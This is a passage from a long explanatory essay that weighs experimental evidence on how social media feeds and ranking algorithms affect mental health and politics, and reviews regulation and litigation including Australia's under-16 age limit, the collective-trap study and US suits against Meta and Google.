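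Haidt and Rausch say experiments confirm that reducing social media use improves adolescent mental health. They rely heavily on a meta-analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, which matches *The effects of social media restriction* by Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025). Every sample in it consisted of adults or college students, with an average age of 23, and Burnell and colleagues concluded that their pooled effect of 0.17 gave "only weak support" to restricting use. A researcher who worked on another review wrote in EducationHQ's *We don't know how the social media ban will impact our kids* that no restriction experiment had included anyone under 16.

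Teenagers may respond differently from the students in the trials. Puberty may make them more sensitive, as Haidt and Rausch believe, or losing contact with friends may hurt them more. The psychologist José César Perales has criticised an article by Odgers's team arguing that bans lack evidence. He pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* that the article was neither a systematic review nor a meta-analysis and drew on two earlier meta-analyses.

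Some harms can be linked to a platform without a randomised trial because they happen on it. In an internal survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. Such harms are serious and widespread, and they are the strongest part of Haidt and Rausch's case. But many of them come from letting strangers contact children, so they support limits on messaging and account recommendations more directly than they support rules on how a feed orders posts.

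Researchers who disagree about effect sizes also disagree about which mistake would be worse. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide on the balance of probabilities, because they think that wrongly delaying children's accounts until 16 would do little harm, while wrongly declaring the products safe would be catastrophic. That argument is persuasive for a child with plenty of friends nearby but less so for an isolated one, and in a survey they cite themselves, 52% of American teenagers said that what they saw on social media made them feel more accepted or supported. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution*, Odgers says she would rather see the services redesigned. Someone who accepts all of Haidt's evidence about harm could still agree with her about the remedy.

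### What Australia's age limit has shown so far

In December 2025 Australia began requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the change and again three months after. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account, and others borrowed an account from friends or family. Daily use held steady among those aged 12 and 13 and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15.

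A government survey found a clearer change in account ownership. Think Global Health's *The rise of social media bans* reported that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52% to 42%. Both results can be true, since a child who loses an account can keep watching on someone else's.

Ferguson argues in *The Kids Are All Right Online* (2026) that the ban was unnecessary and did not work. The early results support his view of how well the ban was working but can't show whether it was necessary. If leaving social media improved a child's mental health by 0.2 standard deviations, and one child in ten left because of the law, the average among all children would rise by 0.02, and researchers would need tens of thousands of participants to detect it. So far Australia has tested whether a government can keep children off these services, but has barely begun to test how staying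 off affects them.

*Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children first use social media may matter as much as restrictions on access. Families who make children wait probably differ from other families in other ways too, so comparing the two groups has the same weakness as the other correlations.

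### Changing only the ranking

To find out what ranking does, researchers have to change the order of the posts people see while they keep using the service. Three research teams have done this on a large scale, and their results seem at first to disagree.

As part of the same partnership with Meta, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 election. Over 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. The change of feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, political knowledge or hostility towards the other party.

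In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change. For about a week during the 2024 US presidential campaign, they used a browser extension to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards political opponents or contempt for democracy, and moved them down the feed for some users and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had roughly the opposite effect. Seeing fewer also lowered anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 while people were using the feed, but these emotional effects had faded by the end of the experiment.

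Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in how many times a day people opened the site. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. A company could therefore probably show fewer hostile posts without losing visits, at least over a week.

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, which found that the ranked feed on X raised engagement, also measured political opinions. Of its 4,965 participants, 76% already used the ranked feed and the rest had chosen the chronological one. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, so some switched ranking on, some switched it off, and others kept the feed they had.

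Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share who regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Switching the ranking off changed the same measure of opinion by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither change altered hostility between the parties or significantly affected well-being.

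### Why switching a feed off may not undo it

According to the researchers, the imbalance arises because ranking changes whom people follow. X's ranked feed showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would remain in their feeds after they switched back.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this by examining each participant's chronological feed at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never switched. Someone who switches back after using the ranked feed sees posts in date order, but from a list of accounts that the ranking helped to choose.

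Guess and colleagues may have found no political effect because nearly everyone in their study had used ranked feeds for years, so any influence on whom they followed had already happened. The study measured the effect of turning ranking off for long-standing users, not what ranking had done to them since they joined. Letting existing users turn ranking off could therefore achieve less than changing the default for new users.

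The explanation isn't proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the imbalance between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, so the evidence that switching the algorithm on has an effect is less precise than the evidence that switching it off has none. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different owners and different kinds of posts.

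The differences between the experiments' results have more to do with what the researchers changed than with how long each experiment lasted, since the longest found no political effect and the shortest found one. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to provoke hostility. Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes thousands of posts in many ways, such as adding entertainment and removing news, and some of the effects may cancel out. A chronological feed also still contains hostile posts by the accounts a person follows. These differences would explain why moving hostile posts changed people's feelings about the other party when turning X's whole ranking on or off did not.

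The political results need care as evidence of harm, because a shift towards conservative opinions is no more harmful in itself than a shift towards liberal ones. A government that treated it as a harm would be taking sides. The better objection, which applies whoever owns the company, is that a company can move opinion in whatever direction its system's design happens to favour, while users can't see how the system works.

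Researchers have mostly tested effects on mental health by removing whole services, and effects on political attitudes by changing the ranking. The one experiment here that measured well-being after changing only the ranking found no significant effect. People may well overuse ranked feeds, as the studies of self-control and stated preferences suggest, but the experiments here do not show that engagement-based ranking makes people depressed.

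### Average users, vulnerable users and everyone else

An average effect of 0.060 from leaving Facebook could be spread across people in different ways, which call for different laws. Everybody might feel very slightly better, or one person in ten might improve by 0.6, more than twice the average benefit of a psychological intervention, while the other nine don't change.

If the harm is small and evenly spread, it can justify only a rule that burdens each user slightly, such as a requirement to offer an off switch.

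A good average outcome is no defence of a product if a minority bears most of the harm, just as a food that most people enjoy can still need an allergy warning. There are hints of such a minority. In the election study, the benefit of leaving Instagram was 0.111 standard deviations for women aged 18 to 24, and less than half that for every other group. In a trial of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, described by Haidt and Rausch, those who limited their use to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious and slept better.

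But researchers can't yet say reliably who is at risk. The result for young women came from an analysis that Allcott and colleagues had not planned. In the 2018 experiment, people who were less happy at the start gained more from leaving Facebook, but the larger study found no significant difference by initial happiness or between heavier and lighter users. A law can protect vulnerable people without restricting everyone else when age identifies them, but if no visible trait does, lawmakers would have to cover all users, perhaps with a protective default that each person can change.

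All these experiments would miss some effects, because a participant who quits still lives among people who haven't. A teenager who quits alone may miss the plans her friends make online, but if her whole class quit, they might make those plans at lunch. Individual trials would then understate the benefit of a collective change. They could also overstate it if the person who quits still hears useful news from friends who stayed.

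Studies of places where a service arrived for everybody at about the same time can capture collective effects. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages in 2004 and 2005, and economists who compared colleges before and after its arrival found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues note that this is roughly 40% more than their own estimate for Facebook. But Facebook had no news feed at the time, so ranking cannot have caused the decline. Haidt and Rausch cite studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that linked the spread of fast internet to worse mental health, especially among young women. Those studies cover whole populations, but fast internet brought games, pornography and streaming as well as social media.

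Ranking may also affect users collectively. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that, across a whole network of users and the prominent accounts they share, a chronological feed would spread attention more evenly over the accounts each person already follows and make the debate as a whole less segregated. Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, had found no change in individuals' hostility. The estimate is counterfactual, and nobody has yet observed the effect on a real platform. Writers might also change what they post if provocative posts no longer brought them readers, which an experiment on a few thousand readers could not detect.

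Harms such as a segregated public debate would give the strongest reason for a rule that covers everyone, because one person can't escape them by changing her own settings. They are also the hardest to establish. Australia's age limit took effect across the whole country at once, so researchers had no comparison group of Australians the same age. A legislature could provide one by introducing a new rule in some regions a year before others.

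## Why users and markets may not correct the harm

If a café plays its music too loud, it either loses customers or turns the volume down, so no law is needed. The case for regulating feeds depends on this kind of correction failing. It could fail for several reasons, and each needs its own evidence because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Present bias makes people overuse apps, but companies could in principle sell them tools to limit their use. To show a market failure, researchers would have to find that people want limits and still don't get good ones. Allcott and colleagues found that people will pay for limits. They also found that participants consistently underestimated their future use, and people who don't foresee a problem are unlikely to look for a solution. Some independent apps make users wait before opening a feed, but most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen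 Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let people override a limit immediately, just when they are most tempted.

Hidden information is a market failure if users would behave differently once they knew how a company had tuned their feed. A company could test this by telling a random group of users what its ranking system is designed to promote and checking whether they change their settings or leave.

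Network effects benefit users, but they become a problem when people stay on a service they think is worse than a rival and would switch if everyone else did. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments with 19,923 American users, that people valued a month of access at between $78 (X) and $101 (Facebook). Their own connections accounted for 8.1% of that value on X (about $6) and 23.7% on Facebook (about $24). Friends therefore seem to keep people on Facebook much more than on X, although the supply of strangers' posts also depends on a service having many users.

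When a service is free, users may not notice its quality falling. If a company with few rivals shows more advertisements or makes its feed harder to put down, users lose more time and get more annoyed, but they see no price increase. To detect this, researchers would have to track advertising and user satisfaction for years and see whether both get worse where competition weakens. Allcott and colleagues suggest that having few networks could reduce the incentive to compete on what benefits users, but they did not measure this effect.

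The remaining possibility is that use harms people other than the user. If it does, some people should be willing to pay for others to stop.

### The collective trap

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They told students about a planned study in which people would deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and asked users three things:

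- how much they would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed
- how much they would need if the researchers had also offered to pay all the other participating students at their university to leave
- whether they wanted all participating students, themselves included, to leave, and how much money they would give up or require for that

To encourage honest answers, the researchers had a computer draw an offer at random and paid the student that amount only if it met her minimum. Overstating her minimum couldn't raise the offer, but it could make her miss a payment she would have accepted.

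| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users need if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| What non-users would pay for users to leave | $65 | $39 |

Suppose a TikTok user has these average values, and that four weeks in which nobody at her university uses the app are worth $0 to her. She would pay $24 for that outcome, so her present situation is worth −$24 to her. If she alone left, she would be another $55 worse off, at −$79. If everyone else had left, using the app would be worth $39 more to her than not using it.

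| | Others stay | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −$24 | about +$39 |
| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

She does better by staying, whatever the others do. But if 100 students all reason this way, each ends up at −$24 instead of $0, and together they lose $2,400. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Even if all 100 agreed to quit, each would be $39 better off going back. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore doubt that helping people coordinate would be enough to end the trap. The $39 is only a rough estimate of what going back would be worth once everyone had left, because students were told that others would be asked to leave, not that all of them would leave, and the rest of the world would still be posting.

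The trap doesn't depend on weak self-control, so it could catch even perfectly disciplined people. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when users who wished the app did not exist were asked why they still used it, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned fear of missing out. The trap also changes how to read the $78 to $101 that Aral and colleagues measured. They asked how much people would need to be paid to give up a platform while others kept it, so part of that amount may be compensation for being left out.

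### Can we trust the students' answers?

No mass deactivation took place. The researchers had said they would run one if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, but their recruiting panel included only about 7% of students at the average college in the sample. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of a deactivation at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely gave answers that were no less negative. Still, one randomly chosen student would have decided for everybody, so a careless answer was very unlikely to have any consequence.

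Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Participants would pay only $6 for everyone to leave Instagram, so the average across all its users could easily favour keeping it.

The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps to test whether students just dislike technology companies or the sight of classmates staring at phones. Only 5% preferred a world without navigation apps. This makes a general dislike of technology an unlikely explanation, but a student could still look down on TikTok in particular.

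Students' answers also depended on how the researchers asked. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) reported that 35% of TikTok users ranked "only I deactivate" as their favourite outcome, yet more than 90% wanted money to do so. The difference might reflect weak self-control or careless answers to hypothetical questions. Nearly all the TikTok users also had Instagram, so the $24 is what they would pay to be rid of one feed while keeping another.

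Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the idea. Their 2026 brief discloses that they founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

The evidence for a trap is fairly strong for TikTok among American students and weaker for Instagram, and it may not apply to teenagers. If teenagers felt trapped, we might expect some relief when Australia closed under-16s' accounts, but the 15-year-olds described in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) were far from happy. This is only weak evidence against a trap, because most under-16s kept using the platforms and so never experienced a collective exit.

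### People leave, and companies notice

Users have some power over platforms, including the option to leave. YPulse's *Internal documents reveal Instagram is struggling to win back teens* (2025) describes Meta's worry that young people couldn't find their friends on Instagram and that its content ran a week or two behind TikTok's. Meta adjusted its algorithm in response. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) reports that Facebook asks people who deactivate their accounts to choose a reason, and that one option is "I spend too much time using Facebook". Many people may also have no problem to solve. A survey covered in Reason's *'Class divide' in teen social media habits could explain differences* (2026) found that most teenagers use social media moderately.

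This kind of competition rewards a company for being more attractive than TikTok, not for helping people stop when they want to. In the two-selves model, a company that makes its feed too hard to put down eventually loses the user, so it has a reason for restraint. The trap weakens that reason, because unhappy users stay. As Donaldson (2026) explains in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, a platform only has to make leaving worse than staying. Bursztyn and colleagues give two examples of features that could do this: TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads from them.

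Leaving can also be hard because the option to delete an account is difficult to find. In *Available but Not Usable* (2026), researchers asked teenagers to find this option in several apps. One participant who had deleted an Instagram account before still needed a hint to find the option there, but called TikTok's process "straightforward".

### What screen-time tools achieve

When Meta launched Take a Break, an Instagram reminder to stop scrolling, it announced in *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021) that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that jurors in Oakland saw internal documents in August 2026 that put the tool's adoption rate at 1.8%. The rate for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications late at night, was 8.7%.

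The two figures for Take a Break are compatible, since 18 out of 1,000 teenagers might turn the reminders on and 17 of those 18 might keep them on. But a parent who had read only the announcement could not have known how few teenagers used the tool, and Meta never shared the lower figure, according to The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*. This is a clear case of hidden information, though it concerns a safeguard and not the ranking.

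TikTok's reminders may have done little even for those who saw them. Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, alleges that a time-limit prompt reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. It also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut their use by more than 10%. Simply telling people to use less doesn't work well either, since most young adults went over the daily limits that researchers asked them to keep, as Dolan (2026) reported in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*

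By contrast, when Allcott and colleagues guided adults through setting limits, 89% used the limits and average use fell. So low take-up of a tool left in a menu doesn't show that people are content with their use. The comparison is imperfect, since teenagers may want such tools less than adults do. But a company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to promote a tool that reduces it.

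Families have found one way to act together without a law. Parents who join the American campaign Wait Until 8th promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined, Allcott and colleagues report. It is harder to see how a whole university could make or enforce such a promise.

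### Have we heard this before?

Critics of regulation see the alarm about feeds as another moral panic, like earlier fears that novels, comic books and television were harming the young. Many of those fears now look exaggerated. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) goes further and argues that talk of addiction may do more damage than the apps.

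Past false alarms are a good reason to start out sceptical, and Nowak notes that clear evidence of harm to most adolescents is still lacking. But they can't settle the question. An alarm may fade because people get used to a harm, and comic books did not adapt to how long each reader looked at a page. The history also has little bearing on the experiments about self-control and the trap, which rely on users' own choices rather than older people's fears.

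### Is regulation paternalistic?

Even if markets fail, it doesn't follow that a government should step in. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. Applied to feeds, the argument runs:

1. An adult may decide how to spend her own time if she harms nobody else.
2. Time spent on a feed mainly affects the person who spends it.
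3. A rule meant to reduce that time replaces her judgement with the government's.
4. A government should not do that for an adult's own good.

So the government should leave her feed alone.

Few people would apply the opening premise to a ten-year-old. Children may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them, and adults already make many decisions for them. The dispute is over whether parents or the state should decide, and it gets harder to resolve as the child approaches 17.

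The trap study found that non-users would pay for others to stop, which challenges the claim that a person's use mainly affects herself. Rules differ in whether they replace her judgement. A rule that closes the app after an hour overrides her choice, while a one-hour limit that she can remove changes the default. If the law only requires the company to offer a limit that works, she decides whether to use it.

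Defaults work partly through inertia. Take a Break is now on by default in teen accounts, according to Android Authority's *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (2026). If most teenagers leave it on, that won't prove they want it, just as the 1.8% figure didn't prove they didn't want it. Asking each user to choose, with neither option preselected, would be better evidence of what they want.

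A liberal's best response is that feeling left out is not the kind of harm that justifies a law. People who hold a party do not wrong those who stay at home, even if people at home are miserable when they see the guests' photos. If feeling left out did justify a law, the same reasoning would apply to much more than feeds. In surveys for the 2023 version of the trap paper, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without such brands, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release new models every other year instead of every year. Hardly anyone thinks the government should set Apple's release schedule. And if a majority could close TikTok, the 40% of its users in the study who did not want everyone to leave would lose something they value.

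This is a strong argument against bans for adults, but a much weaker one against rules that leave the decision with the user. Somebody has to choose the default, and at present a company that profits from longer use chooses it. A limit that users set in advance and can't cancel on impulse helps them act on their own judgement. A rule against hiding comments from people without accounts wouldn't stop anyone from using TikTok, but people who stayed away would miss less, which would give them more choice. Bursztyn and colleagues prefer targeted rules of this kind and doubt that broad limits on adults make sense, since many of the students they studied benefit from the apps and want to keep them.

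## Unfairness, deception and product liability in the United States

American officials and private plaintiffs have challenged feeds mostly under laws that existed before feeds did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. People who believe an app injured them can sue the company behind it for negligence or for making a defective product.

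### The test for an unfair practice

Under section 5(n) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which Congress added in 1994, the FTC can declare a practice unfair only if:

1. the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
2. consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury themselves
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC has to establish all three. A video app might automatically start another clip, choose it by predicted viewing time, and place the option to turn off autoplay several menus deep.

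A practice that harms each adult user only slightly can still cause substantial injury if it affects enough people. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, which would easily be large enough even though it is only about $80 a person. Lost time can count too. In 2016 a federal judge found Amazon liable for charges that children had run up in apps, and treated the time parents spent seeking refunds as part of the injury. But the $20 billion covers whole apps, and the FTC would have to show how much of it autoplay and personalisation cause. The large experiments changed people's access to a service or its ranking, not autoplay. The FTC also could not easily rely on distress, because its 1980 policy statement says that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

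The claim probably fails on avoidability. Courts ask whether people had reason to expect the injury and a practical way to avoid it. An adult who has stayed up too late every night for a month knows about the problem, and she can delete the app. The FTC could reply that people underestimate their future use and that most built-in limits are easy to override. A judge might still hesitate to call an injury unavoidable when it results from weak willpower, because a maker of ice cream could then face the same claim. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had hidden the autoplay switch or turned autoplay back on after an update.

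Whether the benefits outweigh the injury depends on how the FTC defines the practice. If it challenges personalised video as such, the company can count everything people enjoy about the app as a benefit. If it challenges only the decision to leave autoplay on overnight without asking, the benefit is that people who want it on are spared a few taps. The narrower claim also covers less injury, because it includes only overnight viewing.

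Meta lets children open an Instagram account at 13, when the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) no longer requires a parent's consent before a company collects their data. The FTC treats risks to health as a possible substantial injury, and losing sleep before school is more concrete than an adult's regret about a wasted evening. The FTC can act before the injury happens because the unfairness test covers practices "likely to cause" it. It would still need evidence of the risk, and almost all the experiments on social media and mental health studied adults.

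Whether users can avoid a harm depends most on their age. A 13-year-old has less experience of her own habits than an adult and may not understand what the feed is designed to do. The company would say that her parents can set limits, which is a fair answer if the controls work and parents know about them. But parents can't stop viewing that happens without their knowledge while they are asleep. Similarly, parents in the Amazon case could not prevent charges they did not expect.

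Overnight autoplay has little benefit for a 13-year-old, though a remedy that required the company to check everyone's age would reduce adults' privacy. The FTC has challenged a default setting as unfair before. In 2022 it accused Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, of exposing children and teenagers to strangers by leaving voice and text chat on by default. Epic settled and agreed to turn chat off by default for these users.

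An unfairness claim therefore looks promising against overnight autoplay for users the company knows are young, but weak against personalised video for adults. Even if the FTC won, it usually could not fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair practices. Many state laws allow such fines, often for each violation, and some state courts apply an older and looser definition of unfairness.

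### Deception and the suits by the states

Deception is a separate theory. A company deceives consumers if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. A state using this theory has to prove that Meta described Instagram's safety misleadingly, but not that Instagram made any child depressed.

Meta's announcement about its Take a Break reminders, which left out how few teenagers used them, illustrates the test for deception. Even if accurate, the announcement could mislead a parent into thinking that most teenagers were using the tool. A state would also have to persuade the court that the omission mattered, perhaps because parents who knew the real adoption rate would have set limits themselves.

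Tennessee's attorney general made a similar argument about silence at a trial in 2026. Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports that he told jurors Meta's employees had learned from the company's own research of harms to teenagers but never warned the public. Meta's witnesses disputed what the research meant. Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that a safety executive accepted that Instagram addiction might occur but thought the evidence so far showed only "problematic use". If Meta sincerely held that view, denying that Instagram is addictive would be harder to call a lie, though failing to disclose the problematic use could still mislead.

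New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. On 24 March 2026, a jury found that the company had deceived consumers about how safe its platforms were for children, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

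A judge then heard a claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. In August the judge ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treating young people. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), the judge found that features including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations had contributed to depression, anxiety and self-harm. The judge also held Meta partly responsible for child sexual exploitation, so the total doesn't measure the harm of feeds alone. Meta said it would appeal.

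The two awards total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's profit in 2025, which was about $60 billion according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

The multistate case was potentially far more expensive. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, hid the risks and collected data from under-13s without parental consent. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first to try their consumer-law claims, in Oakland from 18 August 2026. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California, the Latest Front* (Bansal, 2026) explained that the jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would have made the final decision. *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the states'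 claims could in theory total $1.4 trillion, nearly the company's market value. That figure came from a filing by Meta, which objected to it.

Meta settled on 26 August, before the jury or the judge decided the claims. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. Hall (2026) reported in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media* that Tennessee's case also ended in a settlement.

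Meta guaranteed only $12 billion of the $17.1 billion headline figure, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. It owes the rest only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* that the payments would run over ten years. The guaranteed part would then average $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

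The changes to the product may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' daily use and night-time access, hide their like counts by default and let them switch to an unpersonalised chronological feed. It must also sort users into under-13s, teenagers and adults within a year, and give an independent auditor access to its data and staff. If its rivals become bound by similar terms, Meta will extend the overnight block and tighten the daily cap.

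Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and critics found gaps in the deal. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that it does not change infinite scroll. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, pointed out that the states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. The chronological feed is only an option, and the low take-up of Take a Break suggests that few teenagers will choose it unless Meta makes it prominent.

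### How private plaintiffs argue defective design

A private plaintiff has to show that a company's conduct injured her in particular. Under traditional product liability law, she might argue that a safer design was available at reasonable cost. But that law developed for physical goods, and an app is arguably a service. Many plaintiffs therefore argue negligence, which requires them to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injury. They may also argue that the company failed to warn them of a danger it knew about.

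Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of injury × size of the loss

Suppose that turning autoplay off for teenagers costs a company $2 per teenager a year, and that an episode of depression causes a loss of $30,000. If the change prevents one episode a year per 10,000 teenagers, it saves $3 per teenager and the company should make it. If it prevents one per 20,000, it saves only $1.50, which is less than it costs. These numbers are invented, and jurors don't usually do this calculation, but whether the company should make the change depends on the effect of a single feature, which researchers have barely measured.

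Causation is harder still. If heavy use doubles a teenager's risk of depression, half of the heavy users who are depressed would have been depressed anyway. With nothing but these statistics, the chance that heavy use caused any one girl's depression is 50%:

probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

In most civil cases a plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not. If she relies only on group statistics, she needs a relative risk above 2, meaning that exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. If heavy use raised the risk of depression from 15% to 17%, the probability that it caused a particular heavy user's depression would be about 12%. A design can therefore cause thousands of cases of depression across a country even though no individual can prove from statistics alone that it caused hers.

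Plaintiffs try to close this gap with evidence about their own lives. California law helps them, because they can prove causation by showing that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, even if there were other causes. The claim still fails if the same harm would have happened without that conduct.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and Google

A woman known as K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the trial, brought the first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* describes her claim that the design of the companies' platforms had led her to use them compulsively from the age of six. She blamed features including infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

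The jury in Los Angeles heard that the plaintiff had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. According to 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, she testified that filters and recommended content had made her more insecure about her looks, and that she had developed body dysmorphia, severe depression and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers also produced a 2015 Meta document in which staff discussed using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain more of them. Such a document is strong evidence of what the company knew or intended, but it can't show what caused her depression.

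The companies argued that other events in her life had caused the harm. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who has long defended legal protection for platforms, notes in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction* (2026) that her life was "full of trauma" and that some evidence suggested social media had helped her cope. He expects most other plaintiffs to have similar histories. Under the substantial-factor test, such a history does not by itself defeat her claim, because a bad childhood and a badly designed app can both contribute to the same depression. It would defeat the claim only if she would have become just as ill without the app, which nobody could observe.

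On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and that their negligence had been a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm. It also found that they had failed to warn of the dangers. The verdict was not unanimous, but California does not require unanimity in civil cases. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million. According to Jarrett (2026), K.G.M. had sought $1 billion in punitive damages.

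The companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reported that she refused on 9 June, finding "substantial evidence" that the design features had caused the harm regardless of what K.G.M. watched. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), from the plaintiff's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes her finding that Meta had never adequately warned of the features' dangers to minors. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

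The verdict is most vulnerable in its separation of design from content. Kuhl repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported. Yet K.G.M. testified that recommended content had worsened her insecurity. Sixteen hours a day of cooking videos would also have deprived her of sleep, but they might not have made her hate her appearance. The jury had to work out how much harm the design would have done with different videos, which no experiment could measure.

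### Section 230 and recommendations

Jurors received that instruction because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the platform. Without this protection, a platform might remove anything that risked a lawsuit, including many accurate complaints about powerful people.

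Congress wrote the law before personalised feeds existed, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether it protects recommendations.

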